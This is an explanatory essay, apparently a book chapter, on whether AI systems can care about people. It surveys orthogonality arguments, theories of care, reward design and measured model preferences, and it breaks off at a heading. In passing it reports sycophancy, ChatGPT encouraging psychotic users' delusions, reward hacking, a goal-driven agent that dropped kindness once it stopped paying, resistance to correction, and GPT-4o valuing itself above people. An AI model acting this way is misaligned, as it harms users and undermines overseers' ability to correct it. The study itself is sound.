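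Newspapers often call AIs psychopaths, and Nerantzi takes the comparison seriously but not literally. Psychopaths are conscious human beings with impaired moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, whereas nobody has good evidence that AI agents feel anything. The comparison works best between "subclinical" psychopaths, who feel no remorse but are self-controlled and often do well in business, and AIs that engineers build to achieve an assigned goal as efficiently as possible. Both can work out how to achieve their goals without guilt or compassion holding them back.

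Nerantzi argues that we should be consistent about AIs and psychopaths, not that AIs should be criminally responsible for the harm they do. Most writers deny that an AI could be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. If that is a good reason, it is also a reason to excuse psychopaths, whom courts currently punish because they know what they are doing. If the courts are right to punish them, a lack of moral emotions cannot be enough to excuse an AI, although the AI might lack something else that responsibility requires, such as the capacity to suffer. She thinks people's choice between these positions shows what they believe criminal law is for. Those who would excuse both want the law to accurately reflect who deserves blame, while those who would hold both responsible want it mainly to support social cooperation.

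This part of her argument is persuasive. Her assumption that a system without feelings cannot treat other people's interests as reasons is more doubtful. The exhausted doctor who feels nothing but still acts for the patient's sake suggests that concern is possible without emotion. But that doctor has felt compassion at other times, so the example does not show that a being that had never felt anything could act for someone else's sake.

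### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon criticise the case for AI risk without relying on any theory of moral motivation. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case nothing follows from combining them.

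The premise about AI escaping human control concerns general intelligence, which is like a person's but much greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a goal that the system already has. Müller and Cannon find that using either meaning in both premises makes one of them doubtful. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. A person whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could ask herself whether this was worth doing, and stop. A far greater intellect should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but has no information about anything beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a system would begin to consider the rest of the world.

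The chess example is dated, because a language model can discuss almost any subject and an agent built on one can use a web browser. Nobody now has to explain how a system limited to a board game could come to deal with anything else.

Their point about reflection is harder to answer. Häggström (2021) agrees that their two premises capture an important part of how many researchers think about the risk, but maintains that the argument still holds. Dung offers the defence that a superintelligence might be able to question its goals but have no motive to change them. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, would normally expect a new goal to lead to fewer paperclips.

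People do change their goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would be different. He first suggests that our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reconsiders. This seems strained. A monk who loses his faith and leaves the monastery has given up something he pursued for its own sake, and it would be odd to say that his only final goals were basic drives. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may simply differ, which is more plausible, but then we can't expect to learn much about machines from the human case.

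Dung's defence works best for an agent with one clear goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect when their goals conflict, and an AI with several vague goals might have to do so too. It could well end up with different goals, but it would have to start from the ones it had. An AI with the conflicting goals of making paperclips and making staples might think hard and reach a sensible compromise without considering people's welfare.

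### Learning about the world and learning to be good

Education often seems to make people morally better, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis for this reason. The forum post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes him as saying that anyone who accepts it "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". This argument is too quick, because education usually works on people who already care about others to some extent. Learning how animals live on factory farms may change what someone eats if they dislike cruelty, but it would not have the same effect on someone who didn't.

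Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests a deeper reason to expect intelligence and morality to develop together, which is that the capacities to respond well to evidence and to ethical considerations have a common root. If they do, removing one would badly damage the other, whereas if engineers added ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part, somebody could remove it and leave the intelligence intact.

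Railton's model is the way children learn. The people around a baby matter more to it than anything else in its world, so it cannot learn to predict that world without learning about them. By about nine months, babies can tell what other people are trying to do. Later they grasp that others may want and believe different things from themselves. They also watch how adults treat third parties, and use this to decide whom to learn from. By three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or hurts someone. Railton thinks general-purpose learning may produce much of this, much as language models learn grammar without anyone programming it in. According to Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, he returned to the subject in his 2022 Uehiro Lectures, asking whether artificial systems could develop cognitively and socially in a similar way.

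Railton finds further evidence in failures of moral development. Psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others, so they struggle to stick to long-term plans. Some manipulative people, whom psychologists call Machiavellian, are intelligent and successful, but he points out that they exploit communities that other people have built. No known human community consists mainly of people who play trust games in the selfish way that economists call rational, and the communities that cooperate best depart most from that behavior. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage.

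Dung replies that Railton has shown at most that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. This underestimates Railton, who is interested in responding to ethical considerations as well as recognising them. He says an AI could respond to them without feelings, by modelling other people's goals and giving those goals weight in its decisions for their own sake.

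Anyone who holds this view has to explain why a highly intelligent AI would give people's interests any weight. An AI has to model people's goals to predict what they will do, but it could use that knowledge against them, as a good poker player does. Railton answers that agents who treat each other well can learn more together. That may be true, but it only gives them a reason to treat each other well. A thousand copies of one AI could share everything they knew and treat each other fairly while giving no weight to people's interests. Human societies have often been loyal and cooperative at home while enslaving foreigners. Railton's argument is stronger for an AI that has to work with people for a long time, but it would weaken as the AI came to need them less.

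The evidence about psychopaths also supports his view less than it appears to. Poor impulse control and poor planning are found mainly in people with the full clinical condition. The subclinical psychopaths Nerantzi describes are just as cold but don't lead chaotic lives, and some are business leaders. If a person can lack compassion and still plan well, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't.

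### The argument from the frame problem

Heylighen thinks that language models have acquired preferences but no inherent values, but argues that they can't separate intelligence from values. No agent can examine everything it might do. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words could write 10,000^500, or 10^2000, different answers of 500 words. Outside games and texts, there is no limit to what might happen next.

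AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. An intelligent agent has to ignore nearly everything except what is relevant, and Heylighen argues that it uses its values to identify what is relevant. For example, a hungry animal notices berries, while a frightened one notices the sound of a twig. An agent that tried to build a neutral picture of the world before deciding which parts mattered would never finish.

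Language models avoid the problem by learning which continuations of a text are plausible. They learn from texts by people, most of whom write things their readers will find acceptable, so the models tend to avoid continuations that people would find monstrous. Given "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to add "wrong" than "a type of motor sport". Heylighen applies this to the paperclip maximiser. A very intelligent language model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible might invent new materials, but it would not propose using human flesh. He puts the probability of that at zero because the idea is so foreign to everything people have written about manufacturing.

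He also argues that a single-minded maximiser would not work because it would have to deal with every possible obstacle, from hurricanes to termites, and each solution could create another problem. For example, replacing wood with metal would prevent termite damage, but the metal could rust.

This last argument would also imply that businesspeople can't become very rich, since they can't list every obstacle either, but some do. Chess programs also have to cope with those 10^88 sequences, and they do so by estimating which positions are promising and looking further ahead only from those. These estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, since they pick out what is relevant, but they are only about winning. So the frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what matters to its goals, but not that people's welfare has to be among the things that matter.

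Heylighen's stronger argument is therefore the one about text, which applies only to systems that learn from what people write. He seems largely right that such a model doesn't start with a bare goal and search all possible means. But human writing also contains propaganda, con men and convincing murderers, and a model has to learn to continue those texts too. Developers then train the model further, and the more this training rewards it for completing tasks, the less its behaviour depends on what a human author would plausibly have written. Dung observes that in reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, however silly, and that some video-game programs have ended up moving in circles for ever because this earned points. He leaves open whether every kind of reward could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence. If only some could,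 there might be a link between intelligence and goals, though not necessarily a moral one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, part of their book's online supplement, that an AI can understand a moral rule without being motivated to follow it. Their example is ChatGPT, which seems to know that people with psychosis should take their medication and get regular sleep, yet has encouraged psychotic users in their delusions. They also point out that people who understand how evolution made them don't devote their lives to donating to sperm and egg banks.

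The comparison with evolution is less apt than the example of ChatGPT, because a biology student reads about natural selection as a fact about the world, whereas training on text directly shapes what a language model does. Heylighen, who warns that chatbots are too eager to please and have made some people's delusions worse, could also say that ChatGPT had absorbed some concern for people with psychosis but that later training to please users outweighed it. But if so, ordinary commercial training can override the morality that a model absorbs from text, and nobody should count on that morality to restrain a much more powerful system. "Concern" may also be the wrong word, since on Heylighen's own account no outcome is good or bad for the model.

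### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine will be more moral. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with nearly 4,000 British participants. In a typical study, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI and rated him or it on a scale from 1 to 7. Some read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely intelligent, and others read that his or its intelligence was very low. Participants rated both Tom and OmegaAI as more moral when the description said they were more intelligent.

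This could just mean that participants expected intelligent agents to understand morality better, which is reasonable. So in later studies Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing the rules and foreseeing harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

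In one of these studies, participants rated either Tom or OmegaAI, described as having very low intelligence. They then read about a breakthrough that made the character superhumanly intelligent, and rated the character again. Moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for OmegaAI, and moral motivation by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants also trusted OmegaAI considerably more after the change, but not Tom. One might have expected the larger increases for Tom, because people depend on each other's goodwill and a clever person has good reason to keep it.

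Myers and Everett call this a "moral illusion" of intelligence. They accept that more capable current AI systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety work. Someone who credits intelligence instead could be badly wrong about a powerful model whose developers skipped that work.

The word "illusion" may be a little harsh. Participants may have thought that a very unintelligent AI had no motives, in which case any increase in intelligence would make it look more willing to help. They may also have drawn on their experience of chatbots, which have become more capable and more polite at the same time. When Myers and Everett asked another group directly what the breakthrough would change, those participants expected it to make OmegaAI more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

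## The view that care is a way of functioning that a machine could have

Railton argued that an AI could give weight to people's goals for their own sake without feeling anything. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a system that did this in the right way would care about people. They treat care as a way of functioning, so a system cares about someone if concern for that person guides what it notices, what it chooses and when it changes its mind. Calling this functional care involves no claim about feeling. People can hold this view and still think that no current machine cares about anybody.

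### Three theories of what caring involves

The view builds on three philosophers who were writing about people, not machines. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He wants this even though he sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small benefit that larger costs outweigh. Watson concludes that valuing something, unlike merely desiring it, involves judging it good or worthwhile. He identifies people's values with the principles and aims that they would defend, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good life. Values must also affect conduct, so if someone never had the slightest inclination to act on a supposed value, that would be evidence that they did not hold it.

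Watson holds that a want is a value because of its source and its role among a person's other wants and aims. This helps the case that machines could value things, because a machine's wants might have the right role. But Watson also describes people brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoil from it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. They may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but they don't value avoiding it. A language model's aversion to lying could likewise be produced by training and expressed in moral language without being a value. Training alone can't disqualify the aversion, since people also learn their real values from others. Whether it is a value depends on whether the model has any judgment of its own that supports it.

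Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, turned from valuing to caring. He says that a person who cares about something is "invested in it", in a passage that Szabat (2014) quotes in *Dlaczego to, o co się troszczymy, jest dla nas ważne*. Such a person gains when it does well, loses when it does badly, and pays it particular attention. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, adds that caring lasts. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and if the desire starts to fade, they regard that as a lapse and try to revive it. By contrast, someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the urge vanished.

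Frankfurt thought that parents usually see their children as valuable because they love them, rather than loving them because they have noticed their value. He also thought that people can make an attitude their own by accepting it, however they came to have it. If he is right, an AI could care about people without first needing an argument that they matter, and the fact that engineers had put that concern there wouldn't count against it.

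Frankfurt believed that caring depends on the ability to step back from one's wants and approve or reject them, which he denied to animals and small children. Watson had already criticised an earlier version of this idea, arguing that a want about a want is only another want, and that a person might not care about that one either. The objection is especially strong for machines, because engineers could easily add a component that approved of a system's goals, and nobody would think this made the system care. *Caring and Internality* goes further and argues that caring doesn't need reflection, since young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care. This seems right about children. If so, caring would be easier for a machine than valuing in the full sense, which still requires endorsement.

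Neither account explains what it is to care about a person. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) points out that a man can care intensely about having his shirts ironed without doing anything for the shirts' sake. Caring for a person means wanting things for that person's sake. Darwall uses this to define someone's welfare as what one ought to want for them insofar as one cares about them. By this definition, a depressed man who prefers to stay in bed may be better off going out with friends, as he might admit himself.

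Darwall defines welfare in terms of care, whereas most people would say that to care for someone is to want what is good for them. His reason is that two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about someone's welfare. He imagines a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends know this and know exactly how the belief affects him, but disagree about whether it is good for him. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about what to want for his sake.

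If so, engineers can't look up a person's welfare and tell a machine to increase it. The machine would have to judge what it makes sense to want for the person, as someone who cared would. Darwall also can't define care as wanting someone's welfare, because his definition would then be circular. He instead treats care as a real psychological state that psychologists can study. In people, this state includes feelings such as sadness on the other person's behalf. Someone who thinks a machine could care has to say that these feelings are only the human way of performing a function that something other than feelings could perform.

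### Five marks of functional care

Together, these theories suggest what to look for in a machine. Suppose that Ruth sends a chatbot her first novel and asks how good it is. The plot collapses halfway through. She mentions that she is about to spend her savings on printing 2,000 copies. She plainly wants praise, but she needs criticism. A system that cared about her would have five marks:

1. **Attention.** Her condition draws the system's attention. It picks up the remark about her savings, although she asked only about the novel, because the remark bears on how things will go for her.
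2. **Weight at a cost.** The system tells her about the plot even if she may give it a low rating or cancel her subscription. If it were honest only when honesty cost nothing, it would be giving her welfare no real weight.
3. **Persistence.** Ruth argues, says that the criticism is cruel, and asks again. The system may find a kinder way to put it, but it doesn't discover on her fourth request that the plot works after all.
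4. **Revision.** Suppose the system gives her a full list of faults and she stops writing altogether. It treats this as a sign that it has served her badly and changes its approach, even if its instructions defined success as an accurate list. This is close to Spivak's idea that a carer answers to the thing itself and not to any measure of it.
5. **Welfare over approval.** The system aims at what is good for Ruth, whether or not she is grateful. Her thanks are welcome evidence that it has helped, but they aren't the goal.

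The first four marks are not enough on their own. The paperclip maximiser would attend to its paperclips, make sacrifices for them, persist, and drop any method that turned out to make fewer. It would care about paperclips much as the man cares about his shirts. A swindler could also be attentive and patient with Ruth for years, because only the last mark requires that the concern be for her.

These marks are partly about what the system would do if circumstances changed, so nobody could check them by reading one conversation. The warehouse agent looked kind until rest breaks no longer served its goal. A tester would have to vary how much the system loses by being honest, and see whether it stayed honest with Ruth when she could not rate its answers and when flattery would bring a higher reward.

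Concern for Ruth's welfare wouldn't entitle the system to make her decisions for her, either. Darwall distinguishes care from respect, which means giving weight to people's choices whether or not those choices are good for them. A toddler's refusal to eat broccoli matters to a parent mainly as a sign of how unpleasant eating it would be, but a grown child's decisions matter in themselves. Ruth is an adult, so if she understands the criticism and still wants to print the book, the system should help her find a good printer.

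### Can a system care if it feels nothing?

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team of engineers and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, one that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. They can give it any ability except consciousness, by which she means felt experience, such as the hurt of pain. Information could still be available throughout the robot for memory and reasoning. She argues that the team could succeed because none of the main capacities a moral agent needs requires experience.

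The robot would first have to act on beliefs and desires. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country uses this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. The robot would also need moral concepts, including the concept of pain. It wouldn't know how pain feels, but it could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do.

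The machine would then have to respond to moral reasons. If the short way home would injure a bystander, it would have to notice this, count it against that route and take the longer one. Finally, it would need to understand why an act is wrong, which Semler explains largely as being able to follow an explanation, give one, and apply it to a new case. She observes that people regularly understand wrongs they can't imagine experiencing. No one knows what it is like to be a suffering octopus, but people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

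Semler's argument conflicts with a view that Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, defended in 2021. Véliz held that people don't need to have felt every kind of pain to be competent moral agents, but they do need some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Everyone who sympathises with an octopus, for example, has felt something themselves. Semler accepts that this limits her argument, since everything that now understands morality has had experiences. But she thinks her opponents must explain why a little experience would be decisive.

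Véliz also thinks that moral agents have to feel moved by moral reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes help others because it is right, and not for the pleasure it gives them, so a robot could simply desire that others be well off. Semler has shown that people don't always act in order to have good feelings, but not that they could act well with no feelings at all. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby isn't doing it for pleasure, but he may still be doing it because of what he feels for the baby.

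A more basic reply grants the machine every ability on Semler's list but denies that these abilities amount to caring. If Ruth loses her savings on a bad book, a friend who cared about her will be sorry, while a chatbot that feels nothing will only have failed to meet a goal. Frankfurt said that people who care are open to loss, and it is hard to see what such a machine could lose. A heat-seeking missile also attends to its target and keeps correcting its course, but nobody says that the target matters to it.

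The comparison with the missile is a little unfair, because a missile fooled by a flare never detects the error, whereas a system with the fourth mark would look for signs that it had been pursuing the wrong thing. But the system would still have nothing to lose, so the reply seems to succeed against anyone who says that functional care is everything people mean by care. Semler accepts part of this, conceding that her robot would not care about others in the sense of imagining how they might feel and being moved by it. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she also argues that a machine without consciousness could not fill some roles in the moral community, and that existing AI systems are not moral agents anyway because they lack the mental states that action requires.

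But the reply does not show that a system without feelings must be indifferent. A system with all five marks would give weight to Ruth's welfare for her sake, even if nothing mattered to the system. Ruth could come to notice the difference between it and the warehouse agent.

### Writing care as mathematics

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, surveys how AI researchers have tried to get machines to do what people want, and compares each method with caring for someone. The simplest approach is to put the other person's welfare into the quantity that the system tries to increase:

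score = T + w × W

Here T is how well the system does its own task, W is how well the person's life goes, and w is how much the person's welfare counts. A system with w at zero is indifferent to the person. Suppose keeping Ruth's subscription adds 10 points to the chatbot's T, and honest criticism makes her 20 percentage points more likely to cancel. Honesty then lowers T by 2 points on average. If it would also raise W by 5 points, the chatbot should be honest when 5w is more than 2, which means when w is above 0.4.

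This captures the second mark well, but someone has to decide how to measure W. If W is Ruth's utility function, which only records what she prefers, the chatbot will praise the novel. If W is how happy she says she is, the chatbot will praise it even more. Christian describes how easily rewards go wrong even between parents and children. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, so she tipped them back onto the floor and swept them up again. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding him water. Christian adds that in a family the carer sets the rewards, as a short-term tactic within a wider concern. The rewards given to a machine carer are supposed to produce that concern in the first place.

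Researchers have also tried to have machines work out what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers the goal that would best explain someone's behaviour and adopts that goal. In the 2000s, a Stanford team used this method to teach a model helicopter stunts from human pilots' demonstrations. Christian compares it with the way 18-month-old children will open a closed door for an adult whose hands are full. The machine has to interpret the goal from the right point of view, so if it sees someone reaching for a cup of coffee, it should pass them the coffee and not try to get it for itself.

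The method fails when what people do is a poor guide to what is good for them, as with Ruth, whose every action shows that she wants praise. A common version assumes that people usually choose what they value more, with probabilities given by the same formula that links a reward model's scores to raters' choices. If a man spends nine free evenings out of ten at a casino, the machine infers that he values the casino about 2.2 units (ln(0.9/0.1)) more than staying at home, and it helps him get there. The method also has trouble with people who can't show what they want, such as an old person who can barely move.

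Most chatbots have been trained on people's comparisons of answers, a method that doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a good answer. People who can't do a backflip can still pick the better of two attempts, and in 2017 researchers used a few hundred such choices to teach a simulated robot to do one. But Christian observes that the method gives the user what a focus group would approve of. This can stop a chatbot from helping somebody build a bomb, but it helps Ruth only if the raters preferred honest criticism to encouragement.

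A third idea is to enlarge what people are able to do. Christian reaches it through E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people live alone underground while a machine meets their every need, until they can no longer manage without it or look after each other. He concludes that real care has to help people to care for one another and, where possible, to stop needing care. Part of this fits a measure from computer science called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005 as, roughly, how much influence an agent's actions can have on the situation it will later be in. In a simple world without chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can reach in a given number of steps. A woman in a wheelchair who can reach 4 places has an empowerment of 2, and a ramp that lets her reach 16 raises it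 to 4.

A machine could build the ramp without knowing where she wanted to go, and not having to infer her goals is a real advantage. But the measure counts options regardless of their worth, so a higher credit limit for the gambler and an uncovered electrical socket within a toddler's reach both count as gains. Marrying, having a child or finishing a novel can close off more possibilities than it opens, so a machine that only maximised empowerment might discourage people from committing to anything. Christian accepts that care for the dying can't aim at independence as bringing up a child does.

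Caring for someone sometimes means refusing what they ask, and Christian suggests several grounds for refusing. The carer may have aims of its own, the person's future self may be grateful, one of the person's goals may be higher than another, or the carer may have some more objective idea of wellbeing. None of the three models can choose between these grounds. More data about behaviour wouldn't be enough either. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting and liking are distinct systems in the brain, so even a perfect record of what people choose would not reveal what they enjoy. This is roughly what Darwall's theory predicts, because it holds that someone has to judge what to want for the person's sake.

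A chatbot built on a language model can now discuss in ordinary English whether printing 2,000 copies would be good for Ruth, although nobody has written a formula for her welfare. The lack of a formula is therefore no longer an obstacle, but the chatbot's conclusion still has to guide what it does.

### Proposals to build care in

Anthropic relies heavily on this ability to discuss reasons. In its constitution for Claude, the company mostly explains what it wants and why, and sets few absolute rules. It asks Claude to care about the people it talks to and others its actions affect, to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and not to flatter them. It hopes Claude will reflect on these values and endorse them as its own. In Watson's terms, the company wants Claude to have values and not just trained aversions.

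The difficulty is that Anthropic also trains Claude on the document. Claude would probably say that it agreed whether or not it had exercised any judgment, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that the company has got things right. Frankfurt would say that people's attitudes can be their own whatever caused them, but he was writing about beings who can certainly reflect on their desires. It would be better evidence if a model used its professed values to criticise something else it had learned in training, such as the flattery that Arora and colleagues observed, and then flattered people less. Experiments are needed to find out whether this kind of training produces lasting concern.

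Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI be given something like maternal instincts. He thinks trying to dominate machines more intelligent than people is hopeless. The only case he knows of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it is a mother and her baby. He argued that a machine that cared in this way would not want to get rid of its concern, because it wouldn't want people to die. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such a machine.

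Hinton's point about not wanting to lose the concern is the best part of his proposal, and it is close to Frankfurt's account of caring. The comparison with a baby is less attractive. Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Darwall's distinction between care and respect explains her worry. A good mother cares for her baby but constantly overrules it, and adults would not want a machine to treat them that way for the rest of their lives.

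In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, suggested building an AI that cares about sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He thought this might be easier than making it care only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He argued that people understand others partly by using the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves, and that this may be why they feel for animals.

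Sutskever's reason depends on machines having feelings, which the functional view of care does not need to assume. An AI that felt nothing would have no feelings to extend to others. Patel raised another problem, which applies if Sutskever is right that the AI would be sentient. There could eventually be trillions of sentient AIs, and an AI that cared equally about all sentient beings might regard people as a tiny minority whose interests seldom decided anything. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

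### Caring about the wrong thing

Blake Elias warned that a machine able to care might care about something other than human welfare. Frankfurt's theory makes this worry more serious. He held that love is not a conclusion from reasons. In his view, even people, who all have a human body, a childhood and a need for company, love different things, and these loves may conflict, often with no way to settle the conflict. A machine that came to care about the elegance of its own code, or about one user at everyone else's expense, would not be making a mistake that argument could correct.

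The marks of care would also make such a concern hard to remove. A system that cared about the wrong thing would make sacrifices for it, persist under pressure and try to keep the concern alive. The fourth mark wouldn't correct this, because a carer revises its view of what is good for the one it cares about without reconsidering whom to care about. Ruth's chatbot might realise that blunt criticism was hurting her, but a chatbot devoted to her sales figures would only look for better ways to sell books.

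Indifference isn't safer, because an indifferent AI with a fixed objective would also have reasons to resist correction if the argument about instrumental convergence is right. But developers who try to build care into a machine have to make it care about the right things, and they need a way to intervene if they fail. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining legitimate human oversight ahead of its other values, because training could have given it bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. Courts expect something similar of parents in custody disputes, who may appeal against a ruling but may not run away with the child. Parents who care more find this harder to accept, and the same might be true of a machine.

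## Do language models have consistent preferences, and do those preferences move them?

A language model will usually choose when asked whether it would rather see ten Americans or one Japanese person saved from a fatal illness. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of answers to questions like this. A capable model's answers are surprisingly consistent with each other, and some researchers take this as a sign that it has values of its own. Others think the answers depend too much on the wording, or that stated preferences mean little unless the model acts on them.

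### What a utility function describes

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem has four conditions, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, lists as completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. For someone choosing what to eat, they mean roughly this:

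1. **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If she prefers curry to soup and soup to toast, she prefers curry to toast.
3. **Continuity.** If soup comes between curry and toast, some gamble between curry and toast is exactly as good to her as soup.
4. **Independence.** If she prefers curry to soup, she also prefers a coin toss between curry and toast to a coin toss between soup and toast. Mixing the same thing into both options doesn't reverse her preference.

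If her choices meet all four conditions, a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To find the numbers, we can set curry at 1 and toast at 0. If she is indifferent between soup and a 70% chance of curry (with toast otherwise), soup gets 0.7. An even chance of soup or toast is then worth 0.35, so she should prefer a 40% chance of curry (with toast otherwise), which is worth 0.4. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature.

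The theorem's numbers are derived from her choices, so they summarise those choices without explaining them. Kitchen scales "choose" the heavier of any two objects, and their choices are complete and transitive. Weight could serve as their utility function, but nobody thinks that the scales value heaviness. A utility function therefore captures values in the sense of preferences shown in choices, but doesn't show whether the system values anything. Consistency doesn't make preferences good either, since, as Andrews points out, a system can satisfy every condition and still have a terrible utility function.

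Applying the theorem also requires deciding which outcomes count as the same. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No utility function fits these choices. But if tea offered alongside coffee counts as a different outcome from tea offered alongside juice, the cycle disappears, because no outcome comes up twice. Anyone who may redefine outcomes like this can fit a utility function to any behaviour, even that of a stone lying still, by assigning 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else.

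The claim that a system has consistent preferences is informative only if researchers decide beforehand which outcomes count as different, and the system could have failed the test. Some fine distinctions between outcomes are fair. For example, a guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but refuses the last one isn't being inconsistent, because taking the last one is rude.

### Forced choices and the price of a life

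Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fixed 500 outcomes in advance, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour one letter. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns this tendency into a 50% preference, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

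They then fitted numbers to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility, μ_x, and a spread, s_x, which allows for a model that doesn't always answer the same way. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model should pick x about 76% of the time. If the spreads were half as large, it should pick x about 92% of the time.

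The researchers tested these utilities on answers they had held back, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also gave more decided answers, and their preferences between gambles came closer to expected utility. For the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the activity inside the network, again more accurately in larger models, so the ranking seems to be more than a pattern in the answers.

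To compare how a model values lives in different groups, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each group, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where U(N) is the utility of saving N lives. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, but b is 2.3 higher for the first. Saving one person in the first country then has the same utility as saving about ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. This method implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and roughly ten Christians for one atheist, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

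### Changing the question

One critic reran the experiment with the published code and suspected that GPT-4o, when asked which state of the world it preferred, was comparing the options as pieces of news. News that doctors have cured an American of malaria is more worrying than the same news about a Nigerian, because malaria is rare in the United States and the case may mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the news about the Nigerian without valuing Nigerian lives more.

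The critic therefore reworded the question to state explicitly that the first group would live and the second would die under option A, and the reverse under option B. The exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and the rate between Christians and atheists from 5.9 to 1.4.

The original paper's first author replied that the longer wording describes different states of the world, so nobody should expect the same utilities. This is a legitimate defence of the model's consistency, but if the two wordings describe different outcomes, the original numbers are little evidence of what the model would do when it could save only one group. The results were alarming because they seemed to show that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person, which is the choice the longer wording describes. The same author reported that the exchange rates also moved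 much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

Mazeika and colleagues found similar rankings when they asked in seven languages, added typing errors, or put the question in the middle of a long software task. The rankings seem to change less when a question is presented differently than when the situation it describes changes. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models claim to follow with their choices in detailed scenarios, and found that even minor changes in context could substantially change the preferences the models expressed.

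*Do LLMs Have Values?* similarly reports that a model's individual answers varied around a stable centre. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with a survey of about 95,000 people. Most models' answers differed more from those of even the most similar country than any two countries' answers differed from each other. One would expect a stable centre if developers had trained a model to play a particular character, but it doesn't make any single answer reliable.

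### More of a good thing

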